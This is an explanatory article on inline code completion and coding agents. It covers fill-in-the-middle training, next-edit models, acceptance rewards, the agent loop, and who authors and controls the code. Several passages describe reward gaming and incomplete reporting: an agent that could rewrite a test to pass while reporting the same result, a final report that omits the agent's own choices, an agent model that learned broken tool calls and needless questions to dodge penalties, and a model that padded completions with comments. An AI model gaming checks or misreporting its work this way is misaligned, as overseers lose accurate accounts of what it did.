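# Inline Code Completion and Coding Agents: Human Authorship and Control

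## What inline completion and coding agents are, and what authorship and control mean

Inline completion and coding agents are two ways of producing code with a language model, a program trained to predict text. An inline completion is a suggestion that appears at the cursor while a programmer types, usually in grey. It enters the file only if the programmer accepts it, usually with the Tab key. A coding agent is a language model that works on a stated task by reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. In chat assistance, which lies between the two, the programmer asks a question in ordinary language and receives an answer, often with code to copy.

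Programmers keep a program's text files in a repository, which also stores the history of those files. A commit is a recorded, reversible set of changes to the files, with an author's name attached. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it is added to the main code. A test is code that runs other code and checks the result.

### An example: limiting retries

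Take a function (a named piece of code that does one job) that downloads a web page:

```python
def fetch_page(address):
    while True:
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
```

If the connection fails, the function ignores the failure and tries again without limit, so a dead server can keep the program busy forever. The function needs a retry limit. Adding one is a small change, but someone has to choose how many attempts to allow, how long to wait between them, and what the rest of the program should receive when the function gives up.

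A programmer who uses inline completion has to find the function and see that the loop is the problem. The programmer deletes `while True:` and types `for attempt in`. The editor suggests `range(3):` in grey text, which would allow three attempts. Tab accepts it, and typing something else dismisses it. Some editors also show next-edit suggestions, which use recent edits to predict changes at the cursor or elsewhere in the code. One such suggestion might be an error message at the bottom of the function. The programmer still runs the tests and makes the commit.

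With chat, the programmer pastes in the function and asks how to stop it from retrying forever. The reply contains a corrected version, which the programmer copies back or, in some editors, applies with a click after looking over the differences.

The programmer gives an agent a written request, such as "make `fetch_page` give up after three failed attempts, and add a test". An interactive agent works while the programmer watches and can reply. It may show permission prompts, which are requests for approval before a single action such as running a command. A background agent works alone while the programmer does something else, and later opens a pull request for the programmer to review.

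Researchers define these categories slightly differently. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, group completion and chat together as "copilots", tools that assist a developer without being in command. They reserve "agent" for systems that, given a task description, can take the same actions as a human developer. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) similarly treats completion and chat as the first generation of tools and agents as the second. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software around the model.

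These categories fit ways of working better than they fit products. Chen and colleagues list Cursor, an AI code editor, among the copilots that do not act autonomously, but *The Evolution of AI-assisted coding features and developer interaction patterns*, an essay by a programmer who uses these tools, describes an agent mode in the same editor.

### From Copilot to background agents

Before 2021, code editors already suggested the next word or line, some of them using early language models. GitHub Copilot began as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) described it as a tool that suggested whole lines or entire functions using the code around the cursor. A year later, GitHub (2022) released it to all individual developers for $10 a month.

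After ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, many programmers began copying code between their browser and editor. According to the *Evolution* essay, Cursor and similar editors were created to end this copying. GitHub also added a chat panel to Copilot and opened the beta to all individual users.

Ververs and colleagues date the arrival of agents in the mainstream to February 2025, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described a command-line tool that could search code, edit files, run tests and make commits. Two background agents followed in May, days apart. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent that ran in the cloud and typically took 1 to 30 minutes per task. Its name can confuse readers of older papers because "Codex" in 2021 meant the model behind Copilot's completions, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The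 Return of Codex AI* (2025) pointed out. On 19 May, GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of its own agent, to which a user could assign an issue (a written task or bug report) as if to a colleague.

Ververs and colleagues next single out November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and agents became reliable enough for many more developers to adopt them. In 2026 Cursor built a new interface around agents but kept the older editor available. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif described a "third era" in which fleets of agents work autonomously. By September 2026, more than two in five pull requests on GitHub started from an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

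Completion remained available alongside newer tools. When GitHub launched its background agent, it listed completions, next-edit suggestions, chat, an interactive agent mode and the new agent as parts of one product, Copilot.

### Why fill-in-the-middle and chat are not opposites

Discussions of completion often mention fill-in-the-middle (FIM), a format for training and prompting a model. The model receives the text before and after a gap and writes what is missing. Discussions of agents often mention chat, which is instead an interface where a person types messages and reads replies.

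The first completion models could only continue a text from left to right. According to the *Evolution* essay, Copilot supported fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion at scale only by May 2023, almost two years after its preview. Both assistants and agents use chat. Chen and colleagues note that Copilot used a light, fast model for completions and offered a choice of other models in its chat panel. OpenHands, the open-source agent in their study, also received its tasks mainly through a chat window. The same request typed into two chat windows may therefore produce five lines to paste in one and a tested change to several files in the other.

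### Four senses of authorship

Suppose a programmer says "I wrote that" about a change that makes `fetch_page` stop after three attempts. They may mean that they composed the code, made the decisions, understand the result, or are responsible for it. A programmer who worked alone and typed every line could usually claim all four.

Composition is the narrowest sense of authorship. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a model that inserts a division by zero while adding a feature. The developer skims the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student cannot enrol at a university. Camargo argues that the model wrote the faulty expression, because reviewing code does not change who produced it. With inline completion, the programmer and the model can each write part of a single line. In the retry example, the programmer typed `for attempt in` and the model supplied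 `range(3):`. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) surveyed a company's employees about mixed cases of this kind. The researchers asked who had authored code that an employee pasted in unchanged, pasted and then modified, wrote after reading the assistant's version, or built from an idea the assistant had suggested. They asked about authorship rather than ownership because the employer held the rights to the code.

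A person can make decisions about code without writing any of it. Planning decisions cover what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change and what code to write. The programmer who told the agent to give up "after three failed attempts" made a planning decision and left the execution to the agent. If the request had been only "fix the endless retries", the agent would have picked the number. Similarly, with inline completion, a programmer who had no number in mind and pressed Tab on `range(3):` let the model set the limit, even while typing most of the function by hand.

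Many people think authorship depends mainly on who makes the decisions. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of people who describe software to a model and leave most of the coding to it, participants said ownership belonged to whoever defined the intent and guided the process. The 33 students in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), who had agents write both the specification and the code, were more divided. Some thought authorship belongs to the person with the idea, while others would have felt the code was theirs only if they had written all of it. Five agreed that the code reflected their ideas but disagreed that it was theirs.

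Understanding is harder to observe. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programming is building a theory of the program: knowing how it behaves, why it has the shape it has, and how to change it safely. Wheeler (2026) starts from that idea in *The Substrate Collapse*. Writing a non-trivial piece of code usually forced its author to form such a theory, at least for a while, so managers and researchers could estimate who understood a system by looking up who had written it. Merging an agent's code doesn't require forming that theory. The commit carries the same name whether the programmer studied the new retry loop closely or never opened the file.

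Wheeler concludes that authorship records are no longer evidence of understanding at all, but the argument supports a weaker claim. If every record is compatible with full understanding and with none, the records can't prove whether an individual understood the code. They could still correlate with understanding across a large group, and Wheeler presents no new data on that. The students' median share of generated code read before committing was 30%, and 15 of them read a fifth or less, which shows how wide the gap between authorship records and understanding can be.

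Answering for code means having to explain it, repair it and accept the consequences when it fails. This sense appears to shift less than the others as models write more. Camargo reports an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants, in which people felt less ownership of the code and gave the AI more credit when it contributed more, but their willingness to accept accountability for working systems stayed comparatively stable. Ververs and colleagues read the writings of four expert early adopters from 2025, then surveyed developers in 2026, and found that accountability was still fundamentally human in both years. The 2024 survey partly qualifies this, since 89.2% of the employees said they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% said the assistant had one.

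More than one party can be answerable for the same code. In Camargo's enrolment case, the developer who approved the change, the team that should have caught the fault and the organisation that must restore the service may all be different. An agent cannot take over the author's role among them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that code review assumes a colleague can explain the change later, but nobody is left to ask once an agent's session ends.

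### Three kinds of control

A person can direct the work beforehand, stop it while it runs, or reject or undo it afterwards.

A programmer can steer a completion by writing a descriptive comment or function name above the cursor. People give an agent longer instructions and also decide what it may access and change. OpenAI's Codex reads standing instructions from a file in the repository called AGENTS.md, where a team could require, for instance, that every network call have a retry limit. At launch, GitHub's agent could push changes only to branches (separate lines of work) that it had created, and it could reach only a short list of internet addresses.

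Being able to stop the tool matters little with completion, since a suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it. To stop an agent, the programmer must be able to see its work and intervene, and a tool may only let them watch. When Codex launched, users could follow its progress in real time, but OpenAI acknowledged that they could not yet correct its course during a task. A programmer who saw Codex set the limit at thirty attempts instead of three would have had to wait for the result and ask for a revision. Permission prompts in interactive agents give programmers a way to intervene, but regularly interrupt their work.

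Afterwards, the programmer can delete an accepted completion, refuse a pull request or reverse a commit. With GitHub's agent, a reviewer can also leave comments asking for changes or edit the code directly. If a repository required reviews, the person who had asked the agent for a pull request could not approve it, so someone else had to. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an update, made soon afterwards, that let people discuss the code without instructing the agent. It acted on a comment only if the commenter had write access to the repository and addressed it by name. Undoing a change has limits that rejecting one does not. Reversing a commit restores the old text of `fetch_page`, but it cannot take back any requests the agent sent while testing its loop against a live website.

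The *Evolution* essay compares the tools to the gears of a car, with completion as first gear, which is slow but gives the most control, and each step up towards agents trading control for speed. This is a reasonable description of what the tools encourage, but how much control a person exercises also depends on habit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work with Cursor's agent. Some tried to hand over the entire task, while others broke it into subtasks with the agent and had it solve them one at a time. A programmer could handle the retry limit in the second way by settling the number of attempts, then reading the new loop, then asking for the test, while another could press Tab to accept a ten-line completion containing the same loop without ever reading it.

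## How completion models learn to fill gaps and predict edits

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from those before it. This works well at the end of a document, but a programmer's cursor is usually in the middle of a file, and the code below it often determines what belongs there. A model that reads only the text above the cursor misses that code. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) showed that rearranging some of the training documents teaches a model to use the code below the cursor, without changing the model's design. Other groups had already tried similar rearrangements, but the OpenAI team measured whether they made models worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction.

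### Moving the middle to the end

Suppose the training data include a finished version of the retry function, with a last line that reports the failure:

```python
def fetch_page(address):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    raise ConnectionError("gave up after 3 attempts")
```

The training software cuts the document at two random points. Here the cuts fall on either side of `range(3):`, leaving a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The software moves the middle to the end and puts a special token in front of each part to mark which one it is. Another special token marks the end. The result is in prefix-suffix-middle order, or PSM (the line breaks around the markers are only for legibility):

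```text
(prefix marker)
def fetch_page(address):
    for attempt in
(suffix marker)
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    raise ConnectionError("gave up after 3 attempts")
(middle marker)
range(3):
(end marker)
```

Training then works as it does for any other document. The model predicts each token from the earlier ones, and the software adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. When the model reaches `range(3):`, the earlier tokens already include the error message about three attempts, so it can infer the number, which it could only guess from `for attempt in` alone.

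The editor sends the model the code above the cursor as the prefix and the code below it as the suffix, followed by the middle marker. The model generates tokens until it produces the end marker, which signals that the new text has joined the suffix.

Bavarian and colleagues also tried suffix-prefix-middle order, or SPM. In the version they used, the prefix runs straight into the middle:

```text
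(prefix marker)(suffix marker)
        try:
            return download(address)
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    raise ConnectionError("gave up after 3 attempts")
(middle marker)
def fetch_page(address):
    for attempt in range(3):
(end marker)
```

Because nothing follows the prefix marker, the example is identical to a PSM example with an empty prefix, so training in one order helps with the other. SPM can also save computation. A model stores intermediate results for text it has processed, and those results depend on everything earlier in the input. When the user types at the cursor, the prefix gets longer, so in PSM order the model has to process the suffix again. In SPM order, the suffix comes first, so its stored results remain valid.

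### What the extra skill costs

The FIM rate is the share of training documents that the software rearranges. In their main experiment, Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size at FIM rates of zero and 50%, both on code and on ordinary text. Although half their training documents were rearranged, the FIM models predicted left-to-right text as well as the others and matched them on standard benchmarks. The researchers' explanation is that cutting a document in three in effect creates three shorter documents, each of which the model still processes from left to right.

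They then compared six rates between zero and 100%. Left-to-right prediction got worse only at 100%, when the model never saw an intact document. Gap filling improved as the rate rose. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, raising the rate from 50% to 90% increased the share of multi-line gaps filled with working code from 40.6% to 44.1%. The standard measure of prediction error hardly changed, so the benefit showed only when the researchers ran the generated code against tests. They recommended a rate between 50% and 90%.

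Not every later developer followed this advice. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports choosing 25% for Mify-Coder as the best balance between gap filling and overall performance. Its published comparison of 15% and 30% used four general coding tests, none of which measured gap filling, and the scores differed by about two percentage points at most. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which rate produces the best completions.

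The order of the parts mattered less than training on both orders. A model trained on an even mix of the two at a 90% rate correctly filled 42.0% of randomly chosen gaps in SPM order and 39.7% in PSM order. A model trained only in SPM order filled 38.6% in that order and 0.7% in PSM order. The position of the cuts mattered more, because programmers often pause in the middle of a word. Models trained only on whole missing lines filled 1.5% of random gaps, while models whose training documents had been cut between any two characters filled 32.1%.

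Models still had difficulty stopping at the right point. Many texts of different lengths can fill the same gap, so a model may keep writing after it should have joined the suffix. In the retry function, it might add its own `try` block above the existing one. General chat models have similar trouble. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), they write code well from a description but may insert it in the wrong place, repeat code above the cursor or overwrite code below it. GitHub therefore trained a separate model for completions. Teaching gap filling to a finished model can take a lot of extra training. Bavarian and colleagues made 16 attempts, and only one matched a model trained on gap filling from the start. That attempt required additional training equal to half the model's original training.

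### Predicting where the next edit belongs

FIM treats the cursor as the place where code is missing. But a programmer who changes `while True:` to `for attempt in range(3):` may next need to raise an error at the bottom of the function, then handle that error in another function that calls `fetch_page`. A next-edit model must predict where the next change goes as well as the code itself. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a separate task.

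*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how Copilot and the code editor Zed predict edits. Typing, deleting, undoing a change, selecting text or moving the cursor can trigger a request to the model. The editor then gathers recent edits, recently viewed code, the code around the cursor, related definitions from other files and any error warnings. The model usually returns a rewritten version of one region of code, and the editor compares it with the original to find the proposed changes. If a change is off-screen or in another file, the editor first offers to take the programmer there.

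GitHub trained its first next-edit model on internal pull requests, and the model did worse than an off-the-shelf language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a user was typing, and it often proposed nothing. Pull requests show the final code without the intermediate edits, their order or the attempts that someone abandoned. They also contain almost no examples of moments when the right action is to change nothing. GitHub then recorded staff volunteers as they edited code, and training on those recordings produced its first model to beat the off-the-shelf ones. A smaller set of carefully selected edits worked better than a larger, less selective one.

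Recorded edits show a model what to do but not which suggestions to avoid, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score higher. A large reasoning model scored the outputs using written criteria for correctness and how easy the displayed change was to read. The team revised the criteria whenever it found a new kind of unhelpful edit. This method doesn't require a record of what the programmer did next, so GitHub could also train on code that lacked one.

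GitHub released three updates in 2025 and reported each as a percentage change from the version then in use, without giving the underlying rates. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of how the number of accepted suggestions changed, shown in the last column:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
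|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The May release had a much higher acceptance rate because programmers saw nearly a fifth fewer suggestions but accepted about as many as before. With the November release, they saw about a quarter fewer and accepted slightly fewer. These updates mainly removed unwanted suggestions, although the accepted ones may also have become longer or more useful.

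Zed had a similar problem with the training data for its Zeta2 model, released in March 2026. It first used commits and asked a language model to reconstruct the edits behind them, but the reconstructed sequences were too clean, with none of the typos and second thoughts of real work. Zed switched to recordings from users who had agreed to share their work on open-source projects. It used only the starting situations from these recordings and had a larger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, write the edits that Zeta2 would learn to reproduce.

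This larger model often undid what the programmer had just typed. Given a few characters of an unfinished word, it tended to delete them as if they were accidental. Zed had to rewrite the model's instructions so that it would treat the latest edit as intentional. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, tests for the same fault. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best version of its model wrongly reversed the user's last edit in 10.0% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for Mercury-Coder, a competing model.

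By 2026, the team behind Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had extended Copilot's next-edit suggestions beyond the area near the cursor to any place in a file (VS Code, 2026). An early version was "too eager to jump", and its frequent suggestions distracted people even when they pointed in the right direction. The released version shows a one-line preview and lets the programmer decide whether to jump to the suggested edit. In September 2026, the team described a single model that combined completions, next-edit suggestions and long-distance next-edit suggestions.

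### Why the models are small

A next-edit model runs many times a minute, and its suggestions are of little use once the programmer has moved on. GitHub found that the most capable models were too slow, while small off-the-shelf models were fast but gave poor suggestions. It therefore trained a small model specifically for this task.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, made the same choice for a system that serves more than 20,000 of its developers. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two models. The first predicts where the next edit belongs, and pressing Tab takes the programmer there. The second proposes the edit, and pressing Tab again accepts it. An eight-billion-parameter version predicted locations with 77.7% accuracy, against 75.6% for a four-billion-parameter version, but the company deployed the smaller one because it was faster. Suggestions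 arrive in under 250 milliseconds.

Small models can also learn to stay in place when no move is needed, an ability that larger general models lack. In the Ant Group tests, Claude 4, which had no special training for the task, found the right location in 67.0% of the cases that required a move but correctly stayed in place in only 9.6% of the cases that didn't. To teach this ability, the developers used another language model to check whether each recorded edit followed from the previous ones, and changed the correct answer to "no change" if it didn't. After this training, the four-billion-parameter model correctly stayed in place 89.4% of the time.

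Reinforcement learning then made the model less restrained. Its accuracy in predicting a new location rose from 72.6% to 75.6%, while its accuracy in staying put fell from 89.4% to 81.6%. Chen and colleagues at Ant Group accepted this trade-off because they considered finding necessary edits more important than avoiding unnecessary suggestions. The scoring may have contributed to the drop, because a correct prediction earned 1 point and any other answer lost 1. When the programmer moved, staying put therefore lost as many points as a wrong jump.

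Ant Group reports "effective" acceptance rates of 51.55% for locations and 43.44% for edits. It calculated these by multiplying the real rates by 1.84, the average number of lines per acceptance, so the real rates are about 28% for locations and 24% for edits. ByteDance found similar rates for edits in a live comparison, where users accepted 23.8% of suggestions from its older model and 24.0% from the new one, not counting suggestions that appeared too briefly.

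ByteDance's new model is faster because it edits the existing code instead of writing out the whole region again. It labels each existing token "keep", "delete" or "replace", marks where new tokens should go, and can change several places at once. This cut the median time the model took from 116 to 70.8 milliseconds. The rate at which programmers accepted its suggestions barely changed, so at these speeds, making the model faster still may do more to lower the cost of running the service than to change what programmers accept.

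Zed also saved time by generating less text. Zeta2 rewrote a large region around the cursor, but its successor, Zeta2.1, rewrites only the part near the change. According to Zed, average output fell from about 270 tokens to 90 and median response time from 189 to 136 milliseconds. The slowest tenth of responses still took at least 350 milliseconds. Acceptance rose by only 0.51%, compared with 30% between the first Zeta model and Zeta2.

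The need for speed also limits the length of each suggestion. Every extra token takes time to generate, so a completion or next-edit suggestion is rarely longer than a few lines, and a programmer can read it all before deciding whether to accept it.

### When to show nothing

The code so far may not reveal what a programmer will do next, so even a perfect model could not always predict it. A good completion tool must therefore recognise when not to show a suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposes estimating the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion and hiding it if that probability is below a chosen threshold. Sometimes the tool can decide before generating anything, because a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next.

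Copilot already had a filter of this kind, which the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Cursor developers wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when not to suggest anything, so they made that choice part of its reward.

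Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of *a*, a rejected one costs *b*, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

*ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) = (*a* + *b*)*p* − *b*

Showing it is better than showing nothing when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Cursor's example uses a reward of *a* = 0.75 and a penalty of *b* = 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. If the programmer has a 40% chance of accepting `range(3):`, the average reward for showing it is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the model should show it. If the chance is 10%, the average reward is −0.15 and the model should show nothing. Only the ratio between the reward and the penalty matters, so a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1 would give the same threshold. Raising the penalty to 0.75 while keeping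 the reward at 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%.

The 25% threshold is a minimum for each suggestion, not a target for the overall acceptance rate. A model that follows the rule perfectly also shows suggestions with a 60% or 90% chance of being accepted, so its overall rate will normally be well above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

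The training data come from users of Cursor Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. The model's suggestions vary somewhat at random, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. The calculation behind each update is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

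In September 2025, Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and dismiss or ignore 54 instead of 75. As with Copilot's May release, the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

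No single threshold suits everyone. Some users told GitHub that its suggestions came too eagerly, while others wanted them sooner and more often. When Windsurf, another AI code editor, tested its models, customers disagreed about which was better. In February 2026, Windsurf added an "aggression" setting that gives users some control over the threshold.

### What an accepted suggestion proves

With all these tools, the programmer can reject a suggestion by doing nothing. At an acceptance rate of 24%, about three out of four suggestions leave the file unchanged. This protection depends on the programmer considering a suggestion before pressing Tab, but the training methods measure only the key press.

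The original retry function has no line at the end to report a failure. If the programmer changes only its first line, to `for attempt in range(3):`, the function stops after three failures and returns Python's empty value, `None`, which the rest of the program may treat as a page. Cursor's example reward would still count the accepted `range(3):` as a success worth 0.75, whether or not the programmer had thought about what happens after the third attempt.

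Developers' reasons for accepting suggestions make such mistakes plausible. Lyu and colleagues analysed survey answers from 269 people, mostly professional developers, recruited through a large IT company and an American university. Only 28.6% said they always reviewed next-edit suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% said they skimmed or rarely checked them. Some 55.0% accepted code because it looked "clean", though 57.2% said they prioritised checking whether it worked. Only 12.3% explicitly checked its security. These figures are all self-reported. Training a model to maximise acceptance rewards code that looks right at a glance, which is often but not always correct.

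Acceptance rate can also mislead the companies that measure it. GitHub found that focusing on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to also count the accepted characters that remained in the code. Its next completion model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut delay by 35%. The new measures also caused problems when an early version, trained with reinforcement learning, favoured longer completions and padded them with comments. GitHub then added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

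Developers often change suggested code soon after accepting it. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes Smart Paste, a Google tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings. Developers accept 45% of its suggestions, but only about 58% of the generated characters remain after 30 minutes. Some of the rest may still have been useful as a first draft. Rejected suggestions can also be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the right function but has the wrong arguments, which a simple reward for acceptance would count as a failure.

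Next-edit suggestions weaken the programmer's control in another way. With ordinary completion, the programmer chooses where to work by moving the cursor. A next-edit model also proposes which parts of the code to change, and so takes over some of the execution decisions. If it suggests an error message at the bottom of `fetch_page`, it also proposes what the rest of the program should receive when the function fails, which is a planning decision. The programmer can refuse each proposal but may stop looking for places to edit that the model doesn't propose.

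Lyu and colleagues warn that programmers may take the absence of another suggestion to mean that the work is finished. Cursor's reward for showing nothing is neutral, but showing nothing can mislead someone who has been moving from one suggestion to the next. A programmer who accepts the retry limit and the error message, then sees no further suggestion, may assume that every function calling `fetch_page` can handle the error. The model may only have estimated a less than 25% chance that the programmer would accept its next suggestion.

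## How coding agents work and how their training differs

A completion model writes one suggestion and stops, and the programmer decides what to do with it. A coding agent runs a language model repeatedly, and the model's output can change files before anyone has read it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex does this on a programmer's own computer. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something such as run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

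### The loop, step by step

The history *h*ₜ contains everything in the prompt at step *t*: the instructions, the request, and all earlier actions and their results. The action *a*ₜ is what the model does next. The observation *o*ₜ₊₁ is what comes back, such as the contents of a file or an error message. One step of the loop is then:

*a*ₜ ~ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

*o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

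The sign "~" means "drawn from". The model supplies π, the probability of each possible action given the history. The computer supplies *p*, so the model can run a test, but the result comes from the computer. The last line adds the action and the observation to the history, and the next step begins.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent the original `fetch_page`, with its endless `while True:` loop, and asks it to "make `fetch_page` give up after three failed attempts, and add a test". The run might go as follows. The last column lists choices the programmer will miss unless they open the log or the changed files.

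| Step | Action | Observation | Choice the programmer may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Search the repository for `fetch_page` | The function and two places that call it | Read the function but not its callers |
| 2. Edit | Change the loop to `for attempt in range(3):` and write a test in which every download fails | The editing tool confirms both changes | Retry at once, without waiting; expect a `ConnectionError` after the third failure |
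| 3. Test | Run the new test | It fails, because the function returned `None` and raised no error | Run only the new test |
| 4. Repair | Add a last line to the function that raises `ConnectionError` | The editing tool confirms the change | Change the function and not the test |
| 5. Test again | Run the new test | It passes | Stop without checking whether the callers can handle the error |
| 6. Report | "`fetch_page` now gives up after three failed attempts, and the new test passes." | None, because the loop has ended | Mention neither the lack of a wait nor the callers |

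The request specified the number of attempts and required a test, but the agent decided everything else. Some of its choices were planning decisions, such as raising an error instead of returning `None`, which determines what the rest of the program receives. At step 4, the agent could instead have changed the test to expect `None`. The test would still have passed, and the final message could have been the same. The message in the table is true, but a caller that cannot handle a `ConnectionError` will now crash where it used to hang.

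Real runs are often longer. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check fixes for 500 real issues from Python projects. The agent averaged 15.1 steps on the tasks it solved. At least one error message appeared in 88.8% of its runs, and about a quarter of those runs still ended in a working fix. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. Many harnesses limit the number of steps. OpenHands' *What Are Coding Agents?* (2026) presents this limit as a way to stop runaway loops from rewriting files they shouldn't touch.

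Even a programmer who reads the whole log cannot see everything that influenced a run. Codex places the programmer's request after a system message, descriptions of the tools, instructions for the particular model, rules about file and network access, and any standing instructions. Messages marked "system" or "developer" take priority over the user's. Codex receives the model's reasoning in encrypted form, with a readable summary. If a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The programmer can still inspect the changed files, but cannot fully read the history on which the agent's later actions depend.

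Codex otherwise avoids altering the history. If the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, the harness adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one in place, because the model can reuse its stored results only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. Putting the suffix first in a completion prompt serves the same purpose.

### Rewarding a finished task

A model that writes good code is not necessarily good at choosing the next action. The 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used solved 4.0% of the SWE-bench tasks without agent training and 26.2% after training on recorded agent runs. In this training, the model learns by imitation, predicting the actions in the recordings much as a completion model learns to predict missing code.

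Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts. In the simplest version, each training task consists of a repository, a written request and a set of tests that the agent cannot change. The model works until it stops, then the training software runs the tests and gives the whole run a single reward:

*R* = 1 if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. Suppose it attempts the retry task five times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.4, so the passing runs score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the failing runs score 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Training makes every action in the passing runs more likely and every action in the failing runs less likely. A pointless search in a passing run therefore gets as much credit as the repair that made the test pass. Over many tasks, pointless searches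 also appear in failing runs, so most of this credit cancels out.

The tests determine which of the agent's choices affect its reward. A version of `fetch_page` that retries at once and one that waits a second between attempts both earn a reward of 1 if the tests count only the attempts. Tests also cannot score everything an agent produces. When Cursor trained its first Composer model, it gave the model a problem description and tools for searching, editing and running commands. The best response could be a code edit, a plan or an explanation. Plans and explanations can't be run against tests, so training this broad also needs other kinds of scoring.

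Completion models can learn from a much quicker signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method behind Cursor Tab. The software records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or ten seconds pass without a Tab. This reward arrives within seconds and depends on whether the user accepts one edit, whereas a test reward arrives after the last step and depends on whether the finished code works.

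The same edit can therefore receive opposite scores. A completion model receives full reward when the programmer accepts `range(3):`, but an agent that made the same edit and stopped would receive nothing if a test expected an error. The agent could also rewrite the whole function in a style the programmer dislikes and still receive a reward of 1.

These rewards suggest a difference in authorship, but this is inferred from their design rather than measured. Training on acceptance rewards a model for proposing what the programmer is willing to write next. Training on tests alone doesn't reward an agent for guessing how long the programmer would have waited between attempts, or for asking. It also doesn't reward the agent for leaving a decision to a person unless the tests depend on that decision.

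Companies can also train agents on people's reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its agent model much as it trains Tab, by turning users' responses into rewards. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor does this because a computer is easy to simulate during training, but the person overseeing the agent is not. Cursor released a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both measures concern what the agent delivered, so even here people were mostly judging results rather than each step.

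The model also learned to avoid bad scores by producing broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. An agent's questions normally give the programmer a chance to decide something. But the number of questions is a poor measure of how much control the user has, because a model can also learn to ask them to avoid a penalty.

### What instruction tuning costs

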